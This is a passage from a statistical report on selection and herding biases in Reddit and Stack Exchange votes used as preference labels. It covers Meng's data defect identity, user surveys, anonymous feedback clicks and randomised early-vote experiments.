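Data are missing at random if the chance that they are missing depends only on things the researcher has recorded. Suppose that 2,000 experienced cyclists and 8,000 beginners read the short reply about the seized pedal, and that 6 percent of the experienced cyclists and 1 percent of the beginners vote, regardless of their opinion of it. If 80 percent of the experienced cyclists and 30 percent of the beginners like the reply, then 40 percent of all readers like it. But the experienced cyclists cast 96 upvotes and 24 downvotes, while the beginners cast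 24 upvotes and 56 downvotes, so 60 percent of the votes are positive.

A researcher who knows which voters are beginners, and what share of all readers are beginners, can correct this distortion. The votes within each group give the correct figures, 80 and 30 percent. Weighting these by the groups' shares of readers, 20 and 80 percent respectively, gives the true 40 percent.

A public file of votes contains neither piece of information. For a researcher who has only the totals, the same votes are missing not at random, because voting is related to opinion and no recorded variable accounts for the relationship.

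Data are also missing not at random if opinion itself affects voting among people who look identical in the records. Suppose that 2 percent of the beginners who like the reply vote, but only 0.5 percent of those who dislike it. The 2,400 who like it cast 48 upvotes and the 5,600 who dislike it cast 28 downvotes, so 63 percent of the votes are positive, although only 30 percent of beginners like the reply. The same votes would appear if 63 percent of beginners liked it and all of them had a 0.95 percent chance of voting. The votes alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct, so a correction needs outside information, such as a survey of nonvoters, or an assumption about how opinion affects voting. On a site with only an upvote button, the data are always missing not at random, because people who disapprove cannot vote.

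Marlin and colleagues found good evidence that opinion affects who gives a rating. In 2006 they surveyed users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, who could rate songs on a five-point scale. Of 5,400 users with at least ten earlier ratings, 65 percent said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94 percent said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78 percent for songs they hated and 37 percent for songs they felt neutral about.

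The researchers also asked the users to rate ten random songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these than among the ratings the same people had given by choice. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed quite well, so the users had not simply become harsher. Part of the difference arose because LaunchCast played people songs that suited their earlier ratings. Listeners could therefore influence what they heard by rating songs, whereas forum readers have no such reason to vote. But if forum readers are also more likely to vote on what they like a lot, a reply that some people love will get more upvotes than one that most people find adequate.

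Marlin and colleagues also warn that testing a model on more self-selected ratings won't reveal the problem. The accuracy figures for SHP have the same weakness.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average. For each person in the target population, let $G$ be 1 if the person approves of a response and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if they vote and 0 otherwise. The average of $R$ is the fraction who vote, $f$, and the average of $G$ is the true approval share, $\overline{G}$.

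The product $RG$ is 1 only for people who both vote and approve, so the approval share among voters is the average of $RG$ divided by $f$. The error is the difference between this and the truth:

$$\frac{\overline{RG}}{f} - \overline{G} = \frac{\overline{RG} - f\,\overline{G}}{f}$$

The top of the fraction on the right is the covariance of $R$ and $G$, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Because $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by $f$ gives

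$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$. It measures how divided opinion is and is largest, at 0.5, when half the population approves. The correlation between voting and approving across the whole target population is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, however it came about. But it assumes no measurement error and requires both upvotes and downvotes. With upvotes alone, the approval share among voters is always 100 percent, so the propensity model is more useful.

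Suppose that 1 percent of readers vote, the correlation between voting and approving is 0.005, and opinion is evenly split. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025. Half the readers approve, but about 52.5 percent of the voters do.

In this example, even a correlation of 0.005 means that approving readers are about 10 percent more likely to vote than the others. The voting rates are 1.05 percent and 0.95 percent, so a million readers would cast 5,250 upvotes and 4,750 downvotes. When only 1 percent of people vote and opinion is evenly split, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, even if every voter approves.

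### What ten thousand votes are worth

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would typically be wrong by the same amount. The typical error of a random sample of $n$ people is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Setting this equal to the error in the identity gives approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In the example, this is 1/99 × 40,000, or about 404. The 10,000 votes from a million readers are worth about 400 random respondents.

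The formula uses the fraction of people who vote, not the number of votes. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and responding, meaning his supporters were less likely to respond than other people. At that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would also be only as accurate as answers from about 400 randomly selected people. Random selection is much more accurate because it keeps the correlation extremely close to zero in a large population. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

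The usual margin of error does not reflect this loss. For 10,000 votes it is about plus or minus 1 percentage point, so a researcher would report approval of between 51.5 and 53.5 percent, which excludes the true 50. If 100 million readers cast a million votes in the same pattern, the margin shrinks to 0.1 points, but the estimate is still 52.5. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that the error bars include only sampling error when they should include total error.

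Under the identity, a higher voting rate reduces the error only if the correlation doesn't grow. Suppose a new page design doubles everyone's propensity to vote, so that 2.1 percent of approving readers vote and 1.9 percent of the others. The share of positive votes is still 52.5 percent, because the correlation has risen to about 0.007, which cancels the gain from the higher voting rate. The error would shrink only if the added votes were less skewed toward approving readers than the existing ones.

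### When the ranking survives

A preference pair records only which response won, so a bias that affects both responses equally does not change the label. Suppose 600 readers approve of response A and 500 approve of response B. If 2 percent of each group upvotes, A gets 12 upvotes and B gets 10, so A still ranks first.

The same holds when readers can also downvote. Suppose that, for both responses, 4 percent of approving readers and 1 percent of disapproving readers vote. A gets 24 upvotes and 4 downvotes, and B gets 20 and 5. The shares of positive votes are 86 and 80 percent, far above the true approval rates of 60 and 50 percent, but A still leads. The odds of approval are four times too high for each response, so the ratio between them is still correct.

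Such comparisons have had mixed results in real surveys. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that a large Facebook survey measured changes in US vaccination much better than its level. But Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* that the same survey ranked the states poorly in March 2021.

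Two responses can have unequal propensities even if each reader is equally likely to vote on either one. The experienced cyclists in the earlier example vote 6 percent of the time and the beginners 1 percent, whichever reply they are reading. If 30 percent of the experienced cyclists and 70 percent of the beginners like the long reply, 62 percent of all readers like it, compared with 40 percent for the short one. Yet the long reply gets 92 upvotes and the short one 120, because the short reply's supporters include more experienced cyclists, who vote more often. The average propensity is 3 percent among readers who like the short reply and about 1.5 percent among those who like the long one.

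A wide lead in upvotes offers some protection against selective voting. Suppose two responses have equal audiences, and one has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. If readers who approve of the leading response are at most twice as likely to upvote it as readers who approve of the other are to upvote theirs, then, chance aside, at least as many readers approve of the leading response. Stanford's experiment with twofold leads may therefore have removed some errors caused by selective voting as well as some caused by chance. But researchers have to assume a limit on the difference in propensity to vote, because they can't derive one from the scores.

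### The missing correlation

A researcher who has only the votes cannot calculate the data defect correlation. Everyone in the file voted, so $R$ is 1 in every record, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Meng adds that a way to estimate the correlation from the sample alone would also reveal the error, and therefore the true value, without any information about the people who didn't vote.

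Researchers can calculate this correlation afterwards if the truth becomes known, as it does in elections. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) did this for the 2024 US presidential election, using a survey of 60,000 people. The survey's organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but Trump's supporters were still underrepresented. The correlation was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 among those who had verifiably voted. For predicting Trump's share in each state, samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22. Texas's 4,222 respondents were equivalent to 19 random ones, and Vermont's 85 were equivalent to 12.

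Chooi also corrected the 2024 estimates with the average correlation from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state shares from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction probably worked so well because the correlation had changed little between the two elections.

Vote data have no equivalent of an election result to show what all the readers thought of two replies. A researcher also can't simply use a correlation estimated from an election, because the error it causes depends on the target population. Ten thousand votes are 1 percent of a million readers, but only one thirty-thousandth of a public of 300 million. Measured against that public, a correlation of 0.0003 causes about the same 2.5-point error. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its voting propensity is difficult too, because the propensities are unknown.

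The identity can still show how much selection would overturn a result. If 1 percent of readers vote and 55 percent of the votes are positive, a correlation of 0.01 is enough for the true split to be even. In that case, 1.1 percent of approving readers and 0.9 percent of the others would have voted. Whether such a difference is likely depends on how voters differ from readers who don't vote.

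## Surveys and activity records: who the voters are

Evidence on how voters differ from other people comes mainly from surveys and activity records. Surveys show who uses Reddit and Stack Overflow, but there is little survey data on who votes there. Activity records show how people vote, usually without showing who they are.

### Who uses Reddit

Twenty-six percent of American adults use Reddit, according to *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), which used a survey that the polling firm SSRS conducted for Pew Research Center. SSRS mailed invitations to 18,800 households chosen at random from the US Postal Service's address list, with two one-dollar bills visible from outside each envelope. It got answers from 5,022 adults, a response rate of 29 percent.

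This survey therefore also has many nonrespondents, but SSRS wrote to them again with a paper questionnaire and a five-dollar bill. Weighting then matched the sample to the adult population on age, sex, education, race and other traits.

The 2013 report that the SHP card cites gives a much lower figure. That spring, Pew Research Center surveyed 2,252 adults by telephone and found that 6 percent of those who were online used Reddit. The comparable figure for 2025 is 27 percent, slightly above the 26 percent for all adults because 4 percent of adults don't use the internet. Pew's results for the years between show steady growth:

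| Year | Share of US internet users who use Reddit | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6% | Telephone |
| 2019 | 12% | Telephone |
| 2021 | 19% | Telephone |
| 2023 | 23% | Web and mail |
| 2024 | 25% | Web, mail and telephone |
| 2025 | 27% | Web, mail and telephone |

Gottfried and Park advise caution in comparing results from before and after 2023, because people may answer differently on paper than on the telephone. But the share had already tripled while Pew was still using the telephone. The growth may now have stopped. Pew's 2026 figure is 25 percent of adults (Bonnett, *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*, 2026). The one-point fall is too small to mean much, since the margin of error is 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026*, 2026).

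A dataset such as SHP contains votes from many years, and the audience was much smaller in 2013 than in 2022, so no single survey describes the people who voted.

Reddit's American users also differ from the public. In 2013, Pew Research Center found that 15 percent of online men under 30 used the site, compared with 5 percent of women of that age and 8 percent of men aged 30 to 49. The 2025 survey still found higher use among men and adults under 30, as well as among Democrats. The differences by education were especially large, with about 40 percent of college graduates using Reddit, compared with 28 percent of adults with some college education and 15 percent of those with a high school diploma or less.

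If a third of the population were at each of these three levels of education, college graduates would make up 48 percent of Reddit's users, and people with a high school diploma or less would make up only 18 percent.

These figures support the SHP card's statement that Reddit users are disproportionately male, but they can't show that users come mostly from Western and English-speaking countries, because Pew surveyed only Americans. They also describe Reddit as a whole, and the people who vote in SHP's cooking forums may well differ from the site's users in general.

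Pew also defines users broadly. It asked people whether they "ever use" Reddit, so someone who lands on a thread from a search engine twice a year can count the same as someone who reads the site every evening. Pew did ask how often people visited four other platforms, including X. Among American adults who used X, 48 percent visited it at least once a day, but 14 percent visited less often than every few weeks. If Reddit's users are similarly mixed, the people who cast most of the votes are only part of Pew's 26 percent.

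### Who uses Stack Overflow

For Stack Overflow, the main source is the company's annual survey of software developers, which is itself an opt-in sample. The latest edition, Stack Overflow (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to *Stack Overflow Survey*, a description on the OECD's AI policy website, the company finds respondents through messages on its site, blog posts, email lists, banner ads and social media.

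Anyone who comes across the survey can take it. Stack Overflow's invitation was *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026), in which the company encouraged readers to share the survey as widely as they could. It also warned that its survey software blocks people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and that some people in China might have trouble with it. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) uses the survey's results but cautions that the respondents selected themselves and may not represent developers worldwide.

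The survey probably reaches the site's committed users most easily, since the company recruits through its own channels. In the previous edition, Stack Overflow (2025), 76 percent of respondents had used the site for at least six years. People attached to the site are presumably more likely both to vote and to fill in a long questionnaire. If so, the survey understates the number of silent readers.

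Even so, most respondents rarely or never take part. In 2025, 82 percent visited at least a few times a month, but 31 percent said they never asked, answered, voted or commented, and another 37 percent said they did so less than once a year. Only about 10 percent took part at least a few times a month.

The answers also suggest that a small group makes most of the contributions. Respondents could choose from seven levels of participation above "never", from several times a day down to less than once a year. As a rough guess, these levels correspond to 700, 300, 150, 40, 10, 4 and 0.5 contributions a year. The 4 percent of respondents in the top three levels, who take part at least a few times a week, would then account for nearly three quarters of all contributions.

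This is only a rough measure of voting, because the question grouped votes with answers and comments. Some people may vote every day and never write anything. About a third of the survey's respondents also skipped the question, and they may well be less interested in the site than the people who answered it.

The survey is less informative about how silent readers differ from participants. A third of respondents considered themselves members of the Stack Overflow community. The share was 37 percent among those who had used it for 11 to 15 years and about 30 percent among newcomers, a smaller gap than one might expect. When the company asked which activities interested them most, respondents' top choice was "read and/or vote on comments", which combines silent reading with active participation. Opening a question from a search or a colleague's link ranked second, and voting on questions and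 answers ranked fifth.

None of this shows whether silent readers would prefer different answers. Researchers would have to show voters and silent readers the same answers and ask for their preferences, much as Marlin and colleagues did with songs.

### Why users are not voters

The make-up of a site's votes depends on how often each group votes as well as on who uses the site, so survey figures for users can't be applied directly to votes. Suppose a survey finds that 60 percent of a forum's readers are men. If men are twice as likely to vote as women, they cast 75 percent of the votes. If women are one and a half times as likely to vote as men, each sex casts half of the votes.

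In Stack Overflow's survey, 31 percent of respondents aged 18 to 24 had used the site for two years or less, compared with 3 percent of those aged 45 to 54. Users need time to earn the reputation required to vote, so young programmers are probably a smaller share of voters than of readers, although the survey doesn't report participation by age.

A skewed mix of voters matters only if the groups prefer different replies, and the traits that surveys record may not be the ones that affect preferences. In the seized pedal example, whether voters have ever removed a pedal probably matters much more than those traits, and Pew doesn't ask about that.

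### A year of clicks on Reddit

Most research on Reddit uses the site's public data, which include scores but no record of people who read without voting. To include these readers, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, asked Reddit users to install a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes on the site from August 2015 to July 2016. The data cover 309 people and 1.8 million interactions, or about 5,800 per person.

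About half of these people voted in less than 1 percent of their interactions. Their propensity to vote on any particular comment was probably lower than the study's percentages, because one page can hold many comments. For example, somebody who opens a thread, reads 50 comments and upvotes one of them might generate three interactions, so the vote would make up a third of the interactions even though the person voted on only 2 percent of the comments.

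People who used Reddit more also cast more votes, mainly because they did more of everything. The share of their interactions that were votes was only very weakly related to their total activity. If two people both vote in 1 percent of their interactions, but one has 1,000 interactions in a year and the other has 20,000, the first casts 10 votes and the second casts 200. Heavy users can therefore dominate the scores even if they are no more likely than anyone else to vote in any given interaction.

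The study's best-known result is how little people read before voting. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73 percent) they had opened neither the post's content nor its comments. About 31 percent of participants looked at the content or comments before fewer than a fifth of their votes, while 17 percent did so before at least four fifths. Frequent voters were no more likely than others to vote without reading.

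Some of these votes may have been reasonable, since a post's title sometimes contains the whole joke. The 73 percent figure also applies only to posts, while the Reddit pairs from Stanford and Anthropic compare comments, which readers can see without clicking. A reader can still upvote a page-long comment after reading only two lines, but click records wouldn't show this.

The participants cast about four and a half times as many votes on comments as on posts. The study's figures on unread content therefore leave out most of the recorded votes, including all those of the kind that become training labels.

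Votes on posts still matter for SHP because they helped determine which questions entered the dataset. If many voters read only the title, a question with a catchy title was more likely to be included than one with a dull title but an interesting problem.

Glenski and colleagues also found that participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Interaction rose slightly just before the 25th post, where Reddit's first page ended by default, perhaps because some people read the list from the bottom. It dropped sharply after that post.

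Participants re-sorted the list in only 3 percent of page loads, and in about two thirds of those they chose to see the newest posts first. These few readers see posts before other people have voted on them, so their votes help determine which posts everyone else sees.

Posts can easily fail at this stage for reasons unrelated to quality. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) cites an estimate that Reddit's users overlooked 52 percent of the most popular links on first submission, and that these links became popular only when someone posted them again.

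The estimates of position effects come from lists of posts. The effects may be larger or smaller for Reddit comments, which are arranged in threads with replies underneath the comments they answer. Popular posts near the top also have high visible scores, which may influence votes too, and only an experiment can separate the two effects.

The researchers recruited volunteers through posts on various subreddits. All of them had accounts, and the extension recorded only what they did while signed in and outside private browsing. It worked in Firefox and Chrome, so it would have missed anything they did in a phone app. People who agree to a year of monitoring for a study of Reddit are probably more interested in the site than the average reader. If they also vote more than average, voting is even rarer among readers in general.

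Glenski and colleagues warn that their sample may leave out whole groups of users, and they draw conclusions only about how people browse and vote, not about what they vote for. Their study is good evidence that voting was rare and uneven among registered users, at least in 2015 and 2016, but it can't show whether the half who seldom voted would have chosen different winners.

### How Stack Exchange selects its voters

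Stack Overflow requires 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, which makes its voters a more select group than Reddit's. The site's point system also influences who qualifies to vote.

The rules have changed over the years. Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) gives the threshold for downvoting as 100 points. It also announced that an upvote would earn only 5 points for a question but still 10 for an answer. Ignoring other sources of points, a user would need two upvotes on answers or three on questions to gain the right to upvote, and ten on answers or twenty on questions to gain the right to downvote.

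These rules therefore let people who answered questions vote sooner than people who asked them. If most askers were beginners and most answerers were experts, experts' votes counted toward the scores earlier and more often.

The rules also discouraged people who could downvote from doing so. In 2010, a downvote took 2 points from the post's author and 1 point from the voter, whereas an upvote took none from the voter. A reader who mildly disliked an answer therefore had a reason not to downvote it, so we should expect the recorded votes to be more positive than the voters' opinions.

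### What visitors without a vote clicked

Stack Exchange sites have an unusual source of evidence on people who can't vote. When anonymous visitors, or registered users with too little reputation, click the voting arrows, the site records the click as feedback, which it stores separately from the votes and never counts in the score.

Ericson, in *If more users could vote, would they engage more?*, compared this feedback with the real votes on Mathematics, Stack Exchange's site for mathematical questions. Ericson, who has used Stack Overflow since its test phase, took daily averages for the week of 4 July 2023:

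| Who clicked | Up, per day | Down, per day | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users entitled to vote | 1,351 | 268 | 83% |
| Anonymous visitors | 796 | 1,278 | 38% |
| Registered users with too little reputation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 47% |

Users entitled to vote cast about five upvotes for every downvote, while anonymous visitors clicked down about eight times for every five times they clicked up. Anonymous visitors also clicked about 2,074 times a day, compared with 1,618 votes from entitled users. The site's scores count only the votes, so they leave out more than half of the clicks on its arrows.

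Registered users below the threshold, shown in the third row, clicked only 17 times over the whole week, too few for their 47 percent to be meaningful. The low count does show that the reputation rule stopped very few registered users who tried to vote, although others may have known about the rule and not tried. Nearly all the recorded clicks that didn't count came from people without an account.

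The totals are consistent with several explanations for the gap. The most obvious is that visitors think less of the answers. Mathematics has many expert users, who may admire a short proof that doesn't help a student arriving from a search engine.

Visitors and regular users may have been looking at different posts. Ericson notes that visitors often arrive through Google, and a search can lead to a question from years ago. Regular users are more likely to be reading that day's questions. The totals also don't separate questions from answers, so some visitors may have clicked out of annoyance at a question that wasn't quite the one they had.

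The rules for downvotes must account for part of the gap, since some voters could upvote but not downvote, while visitors could click either way without penalty. But to explain the whole gap, the rules would have had to prevent seven out of every eight downvotes. Voters cast 1,351 upvotes and 268 downvotes a day, and they would have needed to cast about 2,170 downvotes to match the visitors' 38 percent.

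A feedback click may not mean the same thing as a vote, either. Votes are subject to daily limits and fraud checks, which, as far as Ericson knows, don't apply to feedback. Some visitors may have clicked the arrow by accident or out of curiosity, or clicked many times on different posts. A regular user who downvotes an answer knows that the author will lose points, while a visitor may just be expressing disappointment.

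Finally, both groups selected themselves, so they could have held the same opinions despite their different approval rates. Suppose that 70 percent of the entitled users and 70 percent of the visitors approved of what they read. The voters' approval rate would be 83 percent if approving users were about 2.2 times as likely to vote as disapproving ones. The visitors' rate would be 38 percent if disapproving visitors were nearly four times as likely to click as approving ones. That difference among visitors is quite plausible, because a visitor who finds the solution has good reason to close the page and return to the homework.

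The comparison also covers only one site and one week. Ericson reports finding no site where the same query gave different results, but gives figures only for Mathematics. A week in early July, when many universities are on holiday, may bring a different mix of visitors from a week before exams.

The visitors' harshness affects preference pairs only if the gap between their judgments and the voters' is larger for some answers than for others. For example, visitors might mark down short proofs but not long explanations. Daily totals for a whole site can't show this, but comparing visitors' and voters' clicks on each answer could, and would give researchers a rough check on nonresponse bias.

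Ericson's figures make it hard to assume that people outside the electorate would vote much like those inside it if they could. On Mathematics, people outside the electorate clicked the same arrows on the same site and produced a very different result. Their opinions may have differed, or their reasons for clicking, but either way the recorded votes are a poor guide to how a wider electorate would vote.

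### Free votes

Stack Overflow first offered "free votes" to users below the thresholds as an experiment, and by November 2025 it had extended them to all users. The company said it wanted to teach newcomers how voting works and considered early voting one of the most effective ways to bring them back to the site.

This is close to an ideal test of the reputation rule. By comparing the same answers with and without the free votes, the company could see whether the excluded users would have changed any rankings. The announcement does not report how many free votes people cast, how many were positive, or whether the order of answers changed. The company says it is keeping free votes to attract users, which they could do without affecting the scores.

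Ericson expected a similar proposal to make little difference to the scores. In the Mathematics data, registered users below the threshold together clicked about 2.4 times a day, equal to 0.15 percent of real votes. Even if these users voted ten times as often once their votes counted, they would add only 1.5 percent. Ericson allows for some growth as people discover that they can vote. The effect could be larger on Stack Overflow, which has many more newcomers than Mathematics.

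Ericson also points out that other sites choose their voters differently. On Discourse, a widely used forum program, new members begin to gain trust after they have done some reading. A voting rule like that would include people who read a lot but write nothing, the group Stack Overflow's original rule excluded most thoroughly.

Free votes go only to account holders who lack reputation, so anonymous visitors don't get them. In Ericson's week of data, anonymous visitors clicked the arrows more than 800 times as often as registered users who could not yet vote.

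## Randomised experiments: how visible scores change later votes

A reply with a high score may be good, or it may have received early upvotes by luck. Activity records can't separate the two, because good replies also tend to get early votes. Several research teams have therefore assigned the first vote at random. If the replies that got a random upvote finish with higher scores than the others, the difference can't be due to quality.

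### False votes on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. According to UPI, users viewed these comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times. That is about three ratings per comment and three per hundred views.

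A false upvote made the next person to see a comment 32 percent more likely to upvote it. For example, if 3 in 100 people would have upvoted the comment without it, about 4 in 100 would have done so with it. Comments given a false upvote finished with scores 25 percent higher on average. With only about three ratings per comment, the average gain was probably less than one point. But some comments gained much more, since MIT News reports that a false upvote made a comment 30 percent more likely to reach a very high score.

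False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel them out. The researchers call this a correction effect.

The herding also depended on the topic. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". IT is the closest of these to Stack Overflow's subject matter, so herding may be weaker on Stack Overflow, but a few categories on one site are weak evidence.

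The site listed comments by time, so a false upvote could not move a comment up the page. The experiment therefore comes close to separating the effect of seeing a score from the effect of a better position.

### More voters or changed minds

A visible score can raise later scores by changing readers' opinions or by getting more of them to vote. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect to both, combined with users' general tendency to upvote. Both false upvotes and false downvotes increased turnout.

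Higher turnout can raise a score even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a comment's readers vote, 24 of them up and 6 down, for a score of 18. If the visible score attracts 20 percent more voters, and they split in the same proportions, the expected score rises to about 22.

Herding therefore brings in some voters who would otherwise have stayed silent. These extra voters need not have different tastes from other voters. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment, Taylor writes that the team found little evidence that the false votes attracted different types of people. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so Taylor concludes that opinion change was a significant part of the effect. The team could check this because it observed the same users repeatedly, but it could compare users only on what it knew about them. The extra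 voters may have differed in other ways, such as expertise.

### A different pattern on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran two similar experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014 (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016). Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Another program did the same with the newest comment on a fast-rising post. The programs cast each vote after a random delay of up to 60 minutes. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

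The paper reports results for 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, but its introduction gives the number of comments as 128,316. The difference is 31,830, which is also the number of comments that received a false downvote, so the introduction probably counts that group twice.

The average effects differ from those on the news site:

| What received the false vote | Effect of an upvote | Effect of a downvote |
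|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No reliable change | −37% |

The Reddit averages are sensitive to a few items with enormous scores, because most posts finished with 2 points or fewer and most comments got no votes. Rank-based tests, which extreme scores barely affect, did find a difference between upvoted and untouched comments. Preference pairs depend more on ranks than on averages, so a false upvote may have changed some labels even though it did not reliably raise the average score.

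Uneven group sizes are another weakness of the comment experiment. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote, but the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance can't explain differences this large, so comments may have dropped out of some groups more than others. The post groups are much closer in size, which makes the post results more trustworthy.

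### Why the studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that Reddit ranks by score. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for upvoted posts largely to visibility. An upvote moves a post up the list, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes.

Reddit ranks a comment only against other replies to the same post or comment, so an upvote may do little for a reply that sits under an already prominent comment. A downvote can do much more damage, because Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, and in a long thread one downvote might have been enough to hide a comment. Readers can't correct an unfair downvote on a comment they never see, whereas on the news site a downvoted comment stayed where it was. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not record where each comment appeared.

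The sites also differed in the social ties between their users. Users of the news site could have friends there, and the sociologist Duncan Watts, quoted by MIT News, describes friends correcting negative votes. Reddit had almost no equivalent. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9 percent of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

Timing probably matters less. The news site's false votes arrived immediately, while many of those on Reddit came later, and an upvote added to a Reddit comment after an hour's delay had no detectable effect. But even without a delay, the average Reddit comment lost a lot from a downvote and gained little from an upvote.

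The combined effect of score and position is the relevant one for anyone using Reddit votes as labels, because both influenced the votes in the data.

### Experiments on display order

Position has a large effect even when nobody can see the scores. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, analysed the choices of 1,518 paid participants, who made recommendations from a list of 100 science stories without seeing anyone else's votes. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. Glenski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Reddit browsing logs.

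One version of the list put the most recommended stories first. After about 50 people had taken part, the order hardly changed. The researchers ran this version twice with different participants. For the most appealing quarter of the stories, they found no significant correlation between the vote totals in the two runs. The first participants largely determined which of these stories got the most votes. Another version moved the most recently recommended story to the top, and the results of its two runs were much more similar.

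Hogg and Lerman then added visible vote counts in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) and estimated that the counts affected votes about half as much as position or content did. Participants recommended 50 percent of the stories they opened when the counts were hidden and 66 percent when they were visible. They also spent about 20 percent less time on the task when they could see the counts. The final totals still reflected the stories' appeal about as well as when the counts were hidden.

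Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) are more positive about herding in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*. They compared independent votes on explanations in online courses with votes cast one after another. In an art course, the sequential votes were more concentrated on a few explanations, and the researchers suggest that this helped people find good ones. Herding can help in this way if the early voters choose well.

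*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) reports an experiment that comes closer to a preference pair. Paid workers picked the best answer to questions from Stack Exchange's site for English learners. Some saw random numbers presented as counts of earlier workers' choices, with the highest-numbered answer first. With the numbers and two answers on the page, workers chose the top answer 58 percent of the time, although its position was random. Without the numbers, they preferred the second answer. The numbers had no significant effect beyond that of position, but the higher number always came first, so the experiment could not fully separate the two effects.

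Burghardt and colleagues also found a natural experiment in real votes. In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began ordering them at random. Before the change, the older of two tied answers on Stack Overflow always came first and was up to 30 percent more likely to get the next vote. The effect of position grew with the number of answers on the page.

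In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 10,000 posts on Reddit's r/popular page and found that posts that moved up then drew more comments than similar posts that didn't. They matched existing posts instead of assigning positions at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

### When scores have little effect

People who examine their options carefully seem to resist visible scores. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, enough money to buy two of ten old songs. Star ratings and download counts led participants to listen more but did not change which songs they bought. Purchases did depend on where songs appeared on the screen. Participants spent an average of nearly 17 minutes on the task. Reddit users, who often vote on a post without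 opening it, are probably easier to influence.

The newest large experiment found no herding on Stack Overflow questions, as random upvotes did not lead other users to add more votes. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, upvoted new questions at random in 2022 and compared them with untouched ones, 22,856 questions in all. The upvotes did bring more views and raised the share of questions that got a new answer within four weeks from about 56 to 65 percent.

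This is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Untouched questions gained only 0.07 net votes on average, so even a 25 percent increase would have added less than 0.02 votes, too little to detect reliably. Training pairs also compare answers rather than questions, and answers may attract votes for different reasons.

### How an early vote decides a pair

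Suppose that the short and long replies about the seized pedal are equally good, appear at the same time and would each get 10 upvotes on average. If a stray early upvote raises the short reply's total by 25 percent, as on the news site, that reply will average 12.5. Assuming that the votes otherwise arrive independently, it will finish ahead about 72 percent of the time, leaving aside ties. If both replies got ten times as many votes and the gain stayed at 25 percent, it would finish ahead about 95 percent of the time, so a large total can make an accidental lead look like a firm preference.

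The stray vote can also reverse a real preference. If the long reply deserved 11 upvotes and the short one 10, a stray vote for the short reply would raise it to 12.5 on average and put it ahead. A 25 percent increase can't overcome a wide gap, so keeping only pairs with a twofold lead would remove many of these errors.

Random early votes would favour each kind of reply equally often, so their errors would tend to cancel out across many pairs. But real early voters choose to vote, and their preferences may be unusual. Suppose they favour the short reply in 70 percent of pairs, while later readers like both kinds equally. If the reply favoured by early voters wins 72 percent of the time, the short reply would win about 59 percent of pairs (0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28). Herding therefore biases the labels toward the preferences of a few early voters, even if all later voters are representative.

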